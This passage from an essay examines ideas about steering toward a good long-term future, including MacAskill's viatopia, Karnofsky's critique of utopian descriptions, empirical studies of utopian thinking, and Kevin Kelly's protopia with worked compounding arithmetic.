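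MacAskill's later work gives more reason for doubt. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that we shouldn't expect most people to find the correct moral view and act on it, even in reasonably good conditions, and considers trade between people with different values as another route to a good future. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill suggests that people may have to try very hard to discover what is morally best, including when the answer seems strange at first. People choosing a pleasant place to live aren't making that effort, so migration might eliminate cruel and badly run societies, which would be a large gain, without ever finding the best one.

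### Could markets do the selecting?

In January 2026, Simon also suggested that markets might be the best route to viatopia, because they let a good future emerge without anyone having to define it. He took the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics to imply that markets maximise social welfare if they don't fail. Governments would have to prevent any one superintelligence from dominating, and tax activities that harm third parties. Ord replied that this is a common misreading of the theorems.

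The first theorem applies to an economy where everything that matters to people has a price and no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices. When trading ends there, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. A Pareto efficient outcome can still be extremely unequal. If Ana owns 99 loaves of bread, Ben owns one and both always want more, the division is already efficient, since any loaf for Ben has to come from Ana. In the exchange on Forethought's essay, Ord gave the example of a world that is wonderful for one person and miserable for 8 billion. He wasn't sure that Simon's scheme could lead to anything that extreme, because people who trade freely should end up no worse off than they started. But it could certainly leave billions in poverty, as they are now.

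The second theorem is roughly the converse of the first. Under some further technical assumptions, a market will reach any chosen efficient outcome, including the fairest, if somebody first redistributes what people own in the right way. If a government moves 49 of Ana's loaves to Ben, the two can trade from equal starting points. Ord's point was that the transfer often accounts for most of the progress toward the chosen outcome. The theorem provides no way to choose that outcome or to get Ana to give up the loaves.

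Simon agreed that he had said too little about redistribution. He restated his proposal as a hypothesis that competition, taxes on harmful side effects and redistribution might be enough, and that existing institutions might grow along with the economy. He thought this was a better starting point than designing new institutions from nothing. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) similarly argues that people concerned with the far future have underrated the ordinary tools of liberal societies, and that choosing the right institutions may matter more than imagining the best future.

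Nozick himself noticed the connection with markets. Communities that compete for members resemble firms that compete for workers, and in a stable arrangement each person tends to receive what their presence is worth to the others. He cited economists' results about markets in which no group can do better by breaking away, but warned that his model was too complicated for them to apply directly. Ord's objection applies here too, because people with little to offer will receive little. Nozick's central authority is not allowed to compel one community to give to another, so it couldn't make the transfer that the second theorem requires. Alexander would allow it, and at one point he proposes taxing richer communities to support poorer ones.

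## Why do detailed pictures of an ideal society put people off?

Nozick could recommend his framework without describing daily life inside it. Writers who do describe daily life in an ideal society tend to put readers off, and Holden Karnofsky's *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* argues that this would happen with almost any society they chose. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, worries that people neglect humanity's long-term future partly because they can't picture a good one. When he looked for pictures of one, he found mostly old fiction, and when he asked people at the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies why they had come, a common answer was that it was close by.

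A familiar political explanation is that, after the communist dictatorships of the twentieth century, many people suspect that anyone with a plan for paradise would be willing to kill for it. Karnofsky doubts that this explains the contempt he met, since people with strong views about present-day policy face the same temptation and are rarely mocked for those views. He thinks the description itself puts people off.

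### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Utopias sound dull, in his view, because they contain no trouble. People take satisfaction in meeting challenges, and they make friends by suffering through things together and by joking, often at somebody's expense. Readers who find no trouble in a utopia suspect that it has no friendship either. Kevin Kelly similarly observes that dystopias make better stories.

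Detailed pictures of an ideal society sound homogeneous because they have to show people living in some particular way, and any particular way of life appeals only to a minority. Readers imagine everyone living like that and wonder who is forcing them. These pictures also sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, so an invented world always seems to lack something. Karnofsky thinks an accurate description of today's world would have horrified most people a thousand years ago.

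Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned rural community. Its members work about four hours a day, earn extra leisure by taking unpleasant jobs, and spend the rest of their time on music, literature, chess and tennis. Karnofsky grants that each of these sounds like an improvement for most people, but he pictures fake smiles, half-hearted tennis and a vague pressure not to complain. He is put off further because the community raises its children together, frowns on personal thanks because credit belongs to everyone, and employs counsellors who help members follow a code of self-control.

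Karnofsky took these details from Wikipedia's summary, and almost any novel sounds flat in summary. In the book, a sceptical philosopher argues with the founder at length. The founder wants to find good customs by experiment instead of inheriting them, and the community exposes children to small frustrations so that they learn to bear larger ones. A reader of the summary would therefore wrongly guess that Skinner's society has no difficulty or change.

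Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a rich and peaceful society that its citizens praise but Huxley wants readers to reject. When an official asks some boys whether they have ever had to wait for something they wanted, one recalls how horrible it felt to wait nearly four weeks for a girl. An outsider called the Savage demands poetry, danger and freedom. When the official points out that this also means claiming the right to typhoid and torture, the Savage accepts. Karnofsky suspects that it is easy to turn a utopia into a dystopia this way, because describing any future society in enough detail already makes readers worry about boredom and conformity.

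This explains some of the novel's effect but leaves out the worst of what Huxley describes. The state in the novel grows embryos in bottles and stunts many of them so that they will be content with menial work. Readers object to that because it injures people, and they would still object no matter how lively the prose was.

### Orwell's toothache

George Orwell had made the complaint about dullness in *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, an essay that Karnofsky dates to 1948 but the magazine *Tribune* published in December 1943. Orwell thought that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. Dickens could make the Cratchits' Christmas dinner convincing because the family is usually poor and Christmas comes once a year. Orwell compared designers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. They try to make permanent a relief that people enjoy because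 it is temporary.

Orwell counted Wells among the writers who had failed to make an ideal society appealing. Wells imagined a world without disease, poverty or drudgery, but Orwell doubted that anybody wanted to live in it. He read *Brave New World* as a sign that people had come to fear such a place. Yet Orwell stayed a socialist. He held that socialists were really after human brotherhood, and that they could say which direction humanity should move in without predicting the details. Thinking about the limits of imagination led him to prefer a direction over a final state.

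The toothache comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that happiness depends on contrast. A person without toothache rarely feels any joy about it, and a novel about a man with healthy teeth would be tedious. The man is still better off, and nobody recommends occasional toothache to help him appreciate being without it. If happiness itself depends on contrast, the members of an ideal society will be bored, and every permanent improvement will gradually stop making people happier. But if only descriptions of happiness depend on it, readers may be bored by a society whose members are flourishing. Orwell's examples come from books, so they bear mainly on descriptions.

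### Several hundred ratings

Karnofsky also surveyed several hundred people through Positly, an online service that recruits survey participants. They rated descriptions of utopias, some from existing writings and some his own, on a five-point scale. No description averaged as high as 4.

The highest score went to a society that Karnofsky compares to Nozick's. Its inhabitants may do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy and sell anything and choose their children's education. Technology has made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they like, and everyone "feels happy, wealthy, and fulfilled", with strong friendships. The result surprised Karnofsky, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written around government scored very low.

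Single features scored much higher than whole societies. In a follow-up post from December 2021, *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports scores of 4.5 or more for the statements that no one goes hungry, that there is no violent conflict and that nobody discriminates by race or gender.

An informal poll like this can show that a particular group of people didn't love these particular texts, but not how the general public would react, much less how respondents would feel after living in these societies for a year. The winner's score doesn't measure how much people care about freedom, because the winning text also offers wealth, friends and happiness. A version without those promises still came third, which suggests that freedom accounts for some of the appeal, although readers may take permission to do whatever they want to imply that they can afford to.

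Averages also hide disagreement. If six in ten respondents rated a description 5 and the rest rated it 2, its average would be a disappointing 3.8, even though most respondents would love the society it describes.

Arithmetic could also explain much of why people accept individual features more readily than whole societies. Suppose 90% of people accept each of a society's ten features, and accepting one doesn't change a person's chance of accepting another. Only about 35% of people (0.9^10) would then accept all ten. In practice, people who accept one feature are more likely to accept others, so the true figure would be higher. But even a description that is neither dull nor strange gives each reader more chances to find something to dislike as it gets longer.

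### Vague or repellent

Karnofsky concludes that authors face a dilemma. An author can stress freedom and leave out daily life, as Nozick did, and readers will fill the gap with whatever they like about their own lives. This vision offends few people, but it doesn't move them because they can't picture it. If the author instead describes daily details such as breakfasts and working hours, readers will picture the society clearly but won't want to live there.

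His remedy is to describe several societies in order of how much they differ from the present. The most conservative is exactly like today's world except that nobody gets cancer. The reader can then remove hunger, other diseases and anything else that seems plainly bad. In the most radical, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many people regard as a dystopia.

Between these, Karnofsky puts a world where nobody has to work for food or medical care, violence does no lasting damage, and people devote themselves to art, games and science. One artwork takes its audience through fifty years of a fictional life, in which they fall in love, marry, slowly grow apart and divorce, then walk into a bar where a band is playing music that fits the moment perfectly. People call the whole experience a song. People in this world still envy one another, mock each other's taste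 and fail in their careers. In a slightly more radical version, almost everyone has become calmer and kinder, and Karnofsky admits that it already sounds a little duller.

He then puts all four behind doors in a waiting room. Each citizen chooses a door and a rule for reconsidering. One person might remember a pass code and come back at any time. Another might forget the room, find themselves in it again after ten years, and decide whether to return. Anyone can design a new door.

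This version adds a picture to the framework of communities, and Karnofsky finds it more satisfying than any of the four worlds it contains. It also eases one problem with the freedom to leave, which is that a community can shape what its members want. Somebody who has spent ten years in constant pleasure may well choose ten more, but the rule at least makes them leave the room before deciding. Karnofsky reports no ratings of these newer descriptions, so we don't know whether they avoid the dilemma for anyone else.

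He expects society to improve slowly through many separate decisions, not through people building any of these societies from a design, and he thinks that method is much better than arguing about imaginary societies. His example is sex, which many people now treat about as casually as Huxley's characters do. That would have alarmed readers in 1932, but people who prefer monogamy can still have it. A change that sounds terrible when a novelist applies it to everyone at once may turn out well when people adopt it individually.

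### Lists of improvements and extrapolated joy

Others have tried to describe a very good future without drawing a complete society. *icely's shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, mentions several attempts that are more conceptual than pictorial, including one by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo lists ways life could be better, from curing disease to ending loneliness to abolishing war, and sorts them by whether they concern individuals, their relationships or humanity as a whole. He worried that the items form no single story, then decided this was an advantage, because a grand narrative is more seductive and more likely to miss the point.

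Ngo also keeps a separate list of changes that might matter a great deal, but he doesn't know which direction would be better. People might come to live with almost no secrets or with far more privacy than now, merge their minds or guard their individuality more closely, and let their values drift or hold them fixed. Believers in steady improvement need a list like this because they can't pursue improvement where they can't tell which changes would be improvements. Even the agreed items can conflict, and Ngo notes that growing wealth may have made people's social lives worse.

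The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries more that utopias are too limited than that they sound unpleasant. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of apes who consider whether to evolve into humans and list unlimited bananas as an advantage. Humans do have the bananas, but the apes have missed nearly everything that matters. Carlsmith thinks most detailed utopias make this mistake. An author can avoid it by insisting that the good future is beyond human understanding, but then the author says almost nothing about that future.

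Carlsmith's own method starts from the best moments people have had, such as times of love or joy that made them feel they had been half asleep until then. These moments prove that life can be at least that good, and he asks readers to imagine moving much further in the same direction. But Orwell would reply that the Cratchits' dinner was wonderful because of the other 364 days, and one such evening doesn't show that a lifetime of them is possible. Carlsmith expects that much better forms of experience exist, but he allows that people might turn out not to value anything so far from what they know. He too would leave the details to a wiser and safer civilisation.

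### Does imagining a better society move people to act?

People might enjoy a description of an ideal society and do nothing about it. The sociologist Ruth Levitas proposed that a utopia can give people a standard for criticising their society, a goal to work toward or a mental escape. Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) tested all three in *Functions of Utopia*. They first found that people who were more inclined to imagine ideal societies were more critical of their own and keener to change it, but also more prone to escapism.

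A correlation can't show which came first, so the team also ran experiments. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, a later review by Kashima and Fernando, describes them. American online workers wrote about their "ideal or best possible society". Afterwards they were less satisfied with their society than a control group, less inclined to defend the existing system and more willing to act to change it, but escapism did not rise.

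The team also varied the order of the task. People who imagined the ideal and then compared the present with it became more willing to act than people who began with the present. The researchers took this as support for mental contrasting, the theory that people pursue a goal harder after setting their current situation against it. But people who imagined only the ideal became just as willing to act as those who went on to compare. Either they made the comparison unprompted or it wasn't needed. The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and the experiments measured what people intended to do.

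What people imagine also seems to matter. *Collective Futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies with 595 people in total. Participants pictured the year 2050 after some change, such as success against climate change or looser abortion laws, and rated how society would differ. Expecting people to be warmer and more moral predicted support for the change more reliably than expectations about crime, wealth or technology. Support could instead shape the expectations, since people who already favour a policy tend to expect good results from it. Still, the finding fits Karnofsky's reaction to *Walden Two*, where the short working day mattered less to him than the thought of insincere neighbours.

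In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues compared two ready-made visions of society, an ecological one with just enough for everybody and a high-tech one with plenty. People who liked the green vision were more motivated to change society and more likely to give to the Sierra Club, an environmental charity. Liking the high-tech vision predicted neither. However, the donation test favoured the green vision, because an admirer of robots and space travel has no special reason to support the Sierra Club.

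According to Kashima and Fernando, many people don't want the maximum of everything. Matthew Hornsey, Paul Bain and colleagues asked people in dozens of countries to rate, from 0 to 100, how much freedom, technology, equality, safety and other qualities their ideal society would have. National averages ranged from about 61 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico. This could mean that people prefer moderate societies, in which case utopias put them off by being too extreme and better writing won't help. It could also mean that "absolute" freedom or ambition sounds like a threat to the other qualities.

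Later experiments on climate action have given mixed results. Daysh and colleagues ran two, with 413 and 440 participants, comparing people who imagined a utopia that had adapted to climate change with people who imagined a dystopia or neither. Imagining the utopia made people more hopeful, and hopeful people were readier to act. *From imagination to activism* reports that the exercise also had a direct effect. The same paper describes a study in which people who could more easily envision a sustainable world were more likely to actually write to an environment ministry, but the researchers only measured that ability and did not try to change it. *What could be?* cites an experiment by Bird and colleagues in which utopian thinking left supporters of climate justice less exhausted but had no effect on collective action.

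The effect of imagining an ideal society can also depend on a person's politics. Panayiotou (2020), in *(Im)possible Worlds*, a doctoral thesis with eleven main studies, compared people who imagined an ideal world with people who imagined a realistic one. In one study, imagining an ideal world made liberals more critical of the existing system and conservatives more supportive of it. In two others, shortly before the 2016 American and 2017 British elections, it made people more critical whatever their politics. People with idealistic beliefs about social change were also more willing to justify violence against opposing groups, while those with realistic beliefs tended to support it less. Three follow-up studies only partly confirmed this.

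Even if utopian thinking reliably increased activism, the activists wouldn't all work toward the same political goals. *Utopianism and Politics* (2025) reports that people near both ends of the political spectrum in the United States do somewhat more utopian thinking than people in the centre.

### Bad descriptions and bad societies

Karnofsky claims that pictures of utopia are unpersuasive, but he thinks it a mistake to infer that the societies themselves would be bad. A reader can often tell whether the problem is in the description or the society by asking who supplied the off-putting detail. Karnofsky himself added the fake smiles to his summary of *Walden Two*, and a better summary might leave them out. The stunted embryos in *Brave New World* are Huxley's, and nobody could remove them without changing the society he describes.

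Some details are harder to judge. A community that discourages thanks seems cold to a visitor, but its members might find that the custom frees them from flattery and from feeling indebted. Their testimony would help us judge it, though less if they had learned the custom as young children.

It is easier to persuade people of a direction than of a detailed picture. Far more of Karnofsky's respondents could agree that nobody should go hungry than could agree on a whole society. But "no one goes hungry" is popular partly because it leaves out what people would have to give up to achieve it. A delegate to the talks on space resources could get nearly everyone to agree that poor countries should benefit without bringing them any closer to agreeing on who pays. A detailed picture puts some people off by showing them the sacrifices involved, which they may need to know about before they agree.

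The experiments don't support giving up on final states either. Fernando and colleagues found that people asked to describe a final state were more willing to act. Those people wrote about their own ideal, whereas Karnofsky's respondents read somebody else's, which would explain why the first group was inspired and the second lukewarm. None of these researchers tested whether people are motivated more by the prospect of continued improvement or by a final state. Panayiotou's comparison of ideal and realistic worlds comes closest, and it gives some reason to think that realistic hopes are less dangerous, but little reason to think they are more inspiring.

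## What does protopia claim, and what does it ask people to do?

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the technology magazine *Wired*, says he has never come across a utopia he would want to live in. He recommends a future only slightly better than the present, followed by one slightly better again. He had called this protopia for more than a decade before he made his full case in an essay, *Protopia*. RSS Parrot's feed of his blog, *The Technium*, dates the essay to 27 July 2026.

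Sources differ on when the word first appeared. Gerd Leonhard, another futurist, quotes a 2023 *New York Times* article reporting that Kelly introduced the concept in a 2010 book, but Kelly says he coined the word in 2011. *Protopia* (Eklof, 2024) dates the blog post that introduced it to 19 May 2011, and a notice from that autumn (World Future Society, 2011) credits the same blog. The book, *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010), already distinguishes a direction from a destination, but its index has no entry for protopia. So the idea was in print by 2010 and the word followed a year later. Part of the argument is older, since *That We Will Embrace the Reality of Progress* (Kelly, 2007) compared culture to compound interest.

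### A new problem for every solution

Kelly thinks utopia is undesirable because it would soon bore people and would organise everyone around one value, although people keep changing their minds about what matters most. In a Big Think interview, he imagined two eternal worlds, one that kept getting worse and one that never changed, and said the unchanging one would be the punishment. He also thinks utopia is impossible, because problems drive progress and a society without them would have little reason to advance.

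The argument that a society without problems is impossible is weak. Such a society might well stop advancing, but that doesn't show that nobody could reach it, and its members would already have most of what people want from progress. Kelly's argument that every benefit brings new problems is better. Ships led to shipwrecks, and cheap food led to obesity. Industrial farming solved the problems of subsistence farming but caused immense problems of its own. He expects more powerful inventions to cause bigger problems, and AI to cause the biggest so far. People then invent remedies, which cause further problems, and so on.

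The total number of problems therefore doesn't fall. Kelly wrote in his original blog post, The Technium's *Protopia*, that a protopia contains as many new problems as new benefits. In an interview quoted in Haldar's *Technium*, he said there were almost as many, and acknowledged that most people would conclude that technology makes no difference overall.

Kelly argues that although new problems replace old ones, each cycle leaves people with a few more options, and these accumulate into a net gain. Three centuries ago, most people could become a farmer or a farmer's wife, or perhaps a blacksmith or baker. Someone who leaves a farm for a city today might become a chef, a mathematician or a web designer. Kelly assumes that more options make a better world, which is open to dispute.

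Options can also disappear. In his book, Kelly describes forest peoples who lose the skills to live in the forest within a generation or two after loggers clear their land, so their descendants couldn't go back even if the forest regrew. He regards such cases as deplorable but uncommon. The gain is therefore an average across everyone, and some people end up with fewer choices than their grandparents had.

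### What 1% a year adds up to

Kelly allows that 49% of the world may be terrible, as long as the other 51% is good. Nobody would notice such a small difference in a single year, but he expects it to compound. If the world improved by 1% a year, it would be about 2.7 times as good after a century and about 20 times as good after three. In his book, he counts even a tenth of 1% as progress. At that rate, the world would be only about 10% better after a century and 35% better after three.

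Kelly also gives the 1% two different meanings, that the world gets 1% better each year and that people create 1% more than they destroy. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses and loses 20 a year to fire and decay. If it builds 1% more than it loses, it builds 20.2 houses a year, and the total grows by 0.02%. After a century it has about 1,020 houses. To grow by 1% a year, it would have to build 30 houses in the first year, 50% more than it loses. Creating 1% more than is destroyed therefore produces much slower progress than 1% a year, unless people replace nearly everything they have every year.

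Gains compound only if each one helps produce later ones. If the world instead improved each year by a fixed 1% of its starting level, it would only double in a century and quadruple in three. Kelly expects more than this because new technologies make it easier to invent better ones. That is plausible for tools and scientific knowledge, but less obvious for kindness or good government, much of which each generation has to learn again.

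He concedes that protopia works only if nothing interrupts the compounding, and gives an asteroid strike and a nuclear world war as examples of possible interruptions. The table compares four worlds that all improve by 1% a year until a catastrophe strikes three of them in year 150.

| What happens in year 150 | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 7.3 | 19.8 |
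| The total halves, then growth resumes | 2.7 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| The total halves and growth never resumes | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Everyone dies | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |

In the second world, people need about 70 years to get back to where they were. They never catch up with the first world, and after 300 years they have half as much as people there, whichever year the catastrophe came. They still end up far better off than they began, so Kelly is partly justified in writing that compounding can eventually overcome even the most terrible wars. His claim doesn't hold for the third and fourth worlds, where the loss grows every year because the first world keeps improving.

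The third world could be orderly. Kelly argued in a 2011 post that lawless dystopias don't last, because the biggest bandits suppress the small ones and become a corrupt government. Real dystopias, he says, are more like the old Soviet Union: stifling, bureaucratic and run for the benefit of a few. Such a government could keep order very well and still prevent improvement for as long as it survives.

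If the chance of extinction were 1% every year, 1% annual improvement wouldn't increase the expected total at all, because 1.01 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1. At lower levels of risk, reducing the annual chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point raises the expected total about as much as increasing the rate of improvement by the same amount. Anyone who accepts Kelly's arithmetic therefore has as much reason to prevent disasters as to invent things.

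### Has the world been improving by 1% a year?

Kelly has become more confident about the evidence. In 2007, he thought people's behaviour was the only evidence for the 1%, since they keep moving towards places with more choices. His 2010 book offers five kinds of evidence: longer, healthier and richer lives; better and cheaper tools; a widening circle of moral concern; the move to cities; and the growing complexity of life over four billion years, which he says supports the case without proving it. In 2026 he wrote that the improvement appears in every measurement of safety, health, rights, literacy and opportunity.

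Life expectancy is one of his best examples. In the United States it rose from 47.3 years in 1900 to 75.7 in 1994. Money alone could not have bought this improvement earlier. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the early nineteenth century, died of an infected abscess that a three-dollar tube of antibiotic would cure today. But US life expectancy grew by only half a percent a year, and at Kelly's 1% it would have passed 120 by 1994. Income fits the 1% figure better, since the worldwide average per person, adjusted for inflation, has grown more than tenfold since about 1820, or slightly over 1% a year.

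These gains are recent. An improvement of 1% a year for a thousand years would multiply the total by about 21,000, and nobody thinks life today is 21,000 times better than it was in the eleventh century. Kelly himself describes the world of 500 years ago as one of "change without progress", in which waterwheels never got cheaper, harvests depended on the weather and children could expect to live about as long as their parents had. Yet in the same chapter he describes a steady, measurable rise over hundreds or even thousands of years. He also quotes the economist Julian Simon, who forecast longer lives and higher incomes and claimed that the same forecasts would have come true at any earlier time, though they would often have failed in the world Kelly describes.

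Health and wealth have improved rapidly for two or three centuries, after a very long time with little improvement in either. We can't tell from the data whether this is a permanent change, as Kelly believes, or an unusual episode.

Migration to cities doesn't settle whether life has improved either. Kelly says a million people a week leave the countryside, and he describes them as travelling hundreds of years forward in time. But migrants in 2010 were choosing between a village and a city of the same year, and they could have preferred the city even if both had become worse. Kelly considers people who leave because coffee prices have collapsed or coal mining has poisoned their land, and argues that most migrants come for opportunity. He may be right, but that wouldn't show that the present is better than the past.

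Farmed animals are the clearest case of something that may be getting worse. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counted fewer than 7 billion chickens slaughtered for meat in 1961, and it now counts more than 70 billion a year. The number has grown by roughly 4% a year, four times Kelly's rate for improvement in general and much faster than the human population. Farmers keep most of these birds in crowded sheds and have bred them to gain weight so fast that many have trouble walking.

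Kelly mentions that industrial farming has caused immense problems but doesn't say what they are. In his book he uses figures from the science writer Matt Ridley to answer the charge that progress uses up nature. Feeding the world with the organic methods of 1950 would take 82% of the planet's land, but modern farmers use 38%. Raising animals indoors is one way farmers get more food from less land, so part of what Kelly counts as a solution is itself harmful.

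People who think chickens matter very little can accept these figures and still believe that the world has improved, but there are so many chickens that anyone who gives a chicken's suffering even a hundredth of the weight of a person's may disagree. Kelly claims that progress has occurred in almost every domain "we care about", so whether he is right depends on who "we" are. His evidence of moral progress is that people increasingly extend concern to other primates. But the number of animals in sheds has multiplied even as many people's concern for animals has widened, so progress in moral attitudes is a poor guide to what happens to the animals.

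### Forecast, attitude and rule

Kelly advises people to keep measuring the benefits and harms of what they have made, and to invent remedies for the harms they find. They should then measure the harms of the remedies and compare these with the old harms instead of with perfection. Obesity is a serious problem, for example, but it should be compared with the hunger that cheap food relieved. Kelly also wants people to keep adding options and avoid removing any, which means funding science and staying out of wars. They need institutions to prevent disasters, such as asteroid tracking and nuclear monitoring, and they should try to imagine the few ways things could go right.

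This advice is separate from Kelly's forecast that the world will keep getting slightly better because people are better at solving problems than they realise. He is inconsistent about whether he is forecasting at all. In his 2011 post he called protopia "our destination", but he told Big Think that he was describing wishes, not making a prediction. In his 2026 essay he says that people already live in protopia but also tells them to aim for it.

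Much of the rest of what Kelly asks for is an attitude. He wants people to notice the good 51% and to take a long view when they are discouraged. He doesn't ask them to ignore what is wrong, and compares optimism to a car's engine and pessimism to its brakes.

A person can accept any of these without the others. Someone who expects civilisation to decline still has good reason to monitor harms and prevent wars, and accepting the forecast might lead a person to conclude that progress will continue without any effort. Heather Schlegel, a futurist mentioned in the World Future Society's notice, wanted protopians to tackle big problems actively, which goes further than expecting or welcoming improvement.

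The advice works best as a rule for choosing when people can undo their choices. In the Substack interview *open tab kevin kelly*, Kelly connects protopia with prototyping, in which a designer makes the first version out of cardboard and expects to throw it away. A delegate to the talks on space resources could do something similar by licensing one mine for ten years, seeing who gained, and then rewriting the terms. But nobody could treat a permanent grant of the Moon's ice as a prototype. The rule about options also doesn't settle who should get the ice, because a licence gives one company more options and may leave everyone else with fewer.

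Kelly also says that the remedy for bad technology is better technology, never less of it, and he applies this to AI. That doesn't follow from the rest of his advice, because people who measure harms honestly may sometimes find that the best remedy is to stop. The Amish, whom he admires for choosing their tools together and by a stated standard, reject technologies that pull people apart, though they have slowly accepted mobile phones because these keep scattered communities in touch.

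### Freinacht's capacity to improve

Hanzi Freinacht, the pen name of the writers Daniel Görtz and Emil Ejner Friis, took up Kelly's word and developed the idea further, as solarpunkstories notes in *Protopia or Utopia?* In the definition reproduced in Hudson's *Protopia*, people in a dystopia are stuck in some recurring pattern of suffering, while people in a protopian society are free from such traps and can work to improve their lives. Their freedom gives the society the capacity to become gradually better.

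Kelly's and Freinacht's standards can lead to different judgments of the same countries. One country might discover oil and grow richer every year while its ruler imprisons anyone who reports a mistake. Its neighbour might have a free press and honest elections, but a drought has left it worse off than last year. The first country is doing better by Kelly's standard of yearly improvement, but only the second is protopian by Freinacht's, because its people can find out what went wrong and do something about it.

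Kelly treats protopia as a direction and insists that people never arrive at it, but a society can reach the condition Freinacht describes, and its members then have to preserve it. Freinacht's definition also addresses Kelly's worry about interruptions better, since a bad decade doesn't count against a society that can still recover from it.

Anyone can look up whether life expectancy rose last year, but a society's capacity to change course is harder to measure, because people may not discover they have lost it until they try to use it. On Le Guin's Anarres, no government stops people from starting something new, yet they still struggle to change course.

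Freinacht also wants the members of a society to be able to move in "mutually desirable directions". If this means that everyone has to want a change, it would have ruled out abolishing slavery, since slaveholders objected. On a looser reading, someone has to decide whose objections count, and animals such as chickens can't object at all. The definition also doesn't specify how much better the society should eventually become. A society could keep its capacity for improvement for ever, use it only for occasional small reforms, and remain far from the best future open to it.

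## What is viatopia, and what would count as one?

MacAskill's definition of viatopia includes a standard that Freinacht's definition leaves out. A society qualifies only if its prospects compare well with the best future it could feasibly reach, so a society that is free to improve but rarely does would not qualify. MacAskill coined the name to mean "by way of this place". In a January 2026 Forethought essay, he compares a viatopia to a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life.

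The long reflection is one candidate for a viatopia. But a society might also reach an excellent future through bargains between groups, or through competition between communities, without ever agreeing to pause for reflection.

### Goods for any destination

MacAskill starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things rational people want whatever else they want. Health, freedom of thought and money, for example, are useful whether someone hopes to become a surgeon or a violinist. MacAskill's societal primary goods are the equivalent for a whole society. He suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

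Not everyone wants all of these. Some religious and conservative people think wealth and technology erode the ways of life that matter most. The analogy with Rawls also leaves out distribution. He used primary goods to compare what different people receive, whereas a society can be rich even if one person owns nearly everything. David Mathers, commenting on a forum copy of Forethought's essay, pointed out that it never mentions concentrated power or wealth.

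In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, MacAskill listed questions that a description of a viatopia should answer, putting power first: how many people hold power, whether AI systems or future generations share it, when people make the biggest decisions, and whether they make them by voting, through markets or in some other way. He considers the questions more important than his current answers.

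Wealth and knowledge would help a society with terrible aims as much as one with good ones, so MacAskill adds conditions for steering well. In a viatopia, a wide range of futures stays possible, people are able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments win out in public debate. Decision procedures help people get what they value, and nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

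Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted the conditions about reflection and debate. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and Dai thinks most people have neither the mental capacity nor the philosophical tradition to reflect well. On this view, a society could meet the conditions only after someone discovered the right way to reason about values and convinced nearly everyone else.

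### The definition in numbers

In a footnote to Forethought's essay, MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Expected value is the average value of the society's possible futures, weighted by how likely a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would judge each to be. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile, or about as good as the best of 10,000 histories of the world from today that the observer considers equally likely.

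MacAskill sets the standard at a percentile rather than at the best outcome imaginable, which keeps extremely unlikely outcomes from changing it. Suppose somebody discovered a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future five times as good as the previous maximum. If the maximum were the standard, a society that had scored 50% would drop to 10%, although its prospects had barely changed.

The table applies the definition to three invented societies. The best feasible outcome has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, August 2025).

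| Society | Possible futures | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 60% chance of 0.9, 40% chance of 0 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Comfortable | 95% chance of 0.4, 5% chance of 0.9 | 0.425 | No |
| Settled | 0.55 for certain | 0.55 | Yes |

The comfortable society fails, although its people are almost certain to live pleasantly. The risky society passes despite a 40% chance of extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the very low risk of catastrophe on MacAskill's list. The settled society also passes, although it has no chance of a near-best future, which would need a value of 0.9.

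MacAskill's looser descriptions would give different results. In the interview, he called viatopia a state "on track to produce a near-best future", meaning one at least 90% as good as the best we could have. The settled society isn't on track for that, and it is unclear whether a 60% chance is enough to count as on track. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which came earlier, requires only that society can guide itself toward such a future. A society might have that ability but never use it, and its expected value would then be low.

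The footnote also allows for other moral outlooks. An "outcome" is the whole history of a society, so someone who thinks no future imposed by a dictator could be near-best can score such a future accordingly. For people who deny that value comes in amounts, MacAskill suggests requiring a viatopia to have a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The risky society would probably fail that test.

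The values in the table represent preferences between gambles. Someone who values a future at 0.5 is indifferent between getting it for certain and tossing a coin between the best feasible future and extinction. Anyone who values the comfortable society at 0.425 must therefore prefer the coin toss. Many people would refuse the toss, so they value the comfortable society at more than 0.5, and by their values it is a viatopia. MacAskill needs a reason to think that a pleasant future could be worth so much less than the best one.

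### The narrow target

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that very good futures are a narrow target. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They claim that even this future could miss most of the value within reach, and that the people living in it might never notice.

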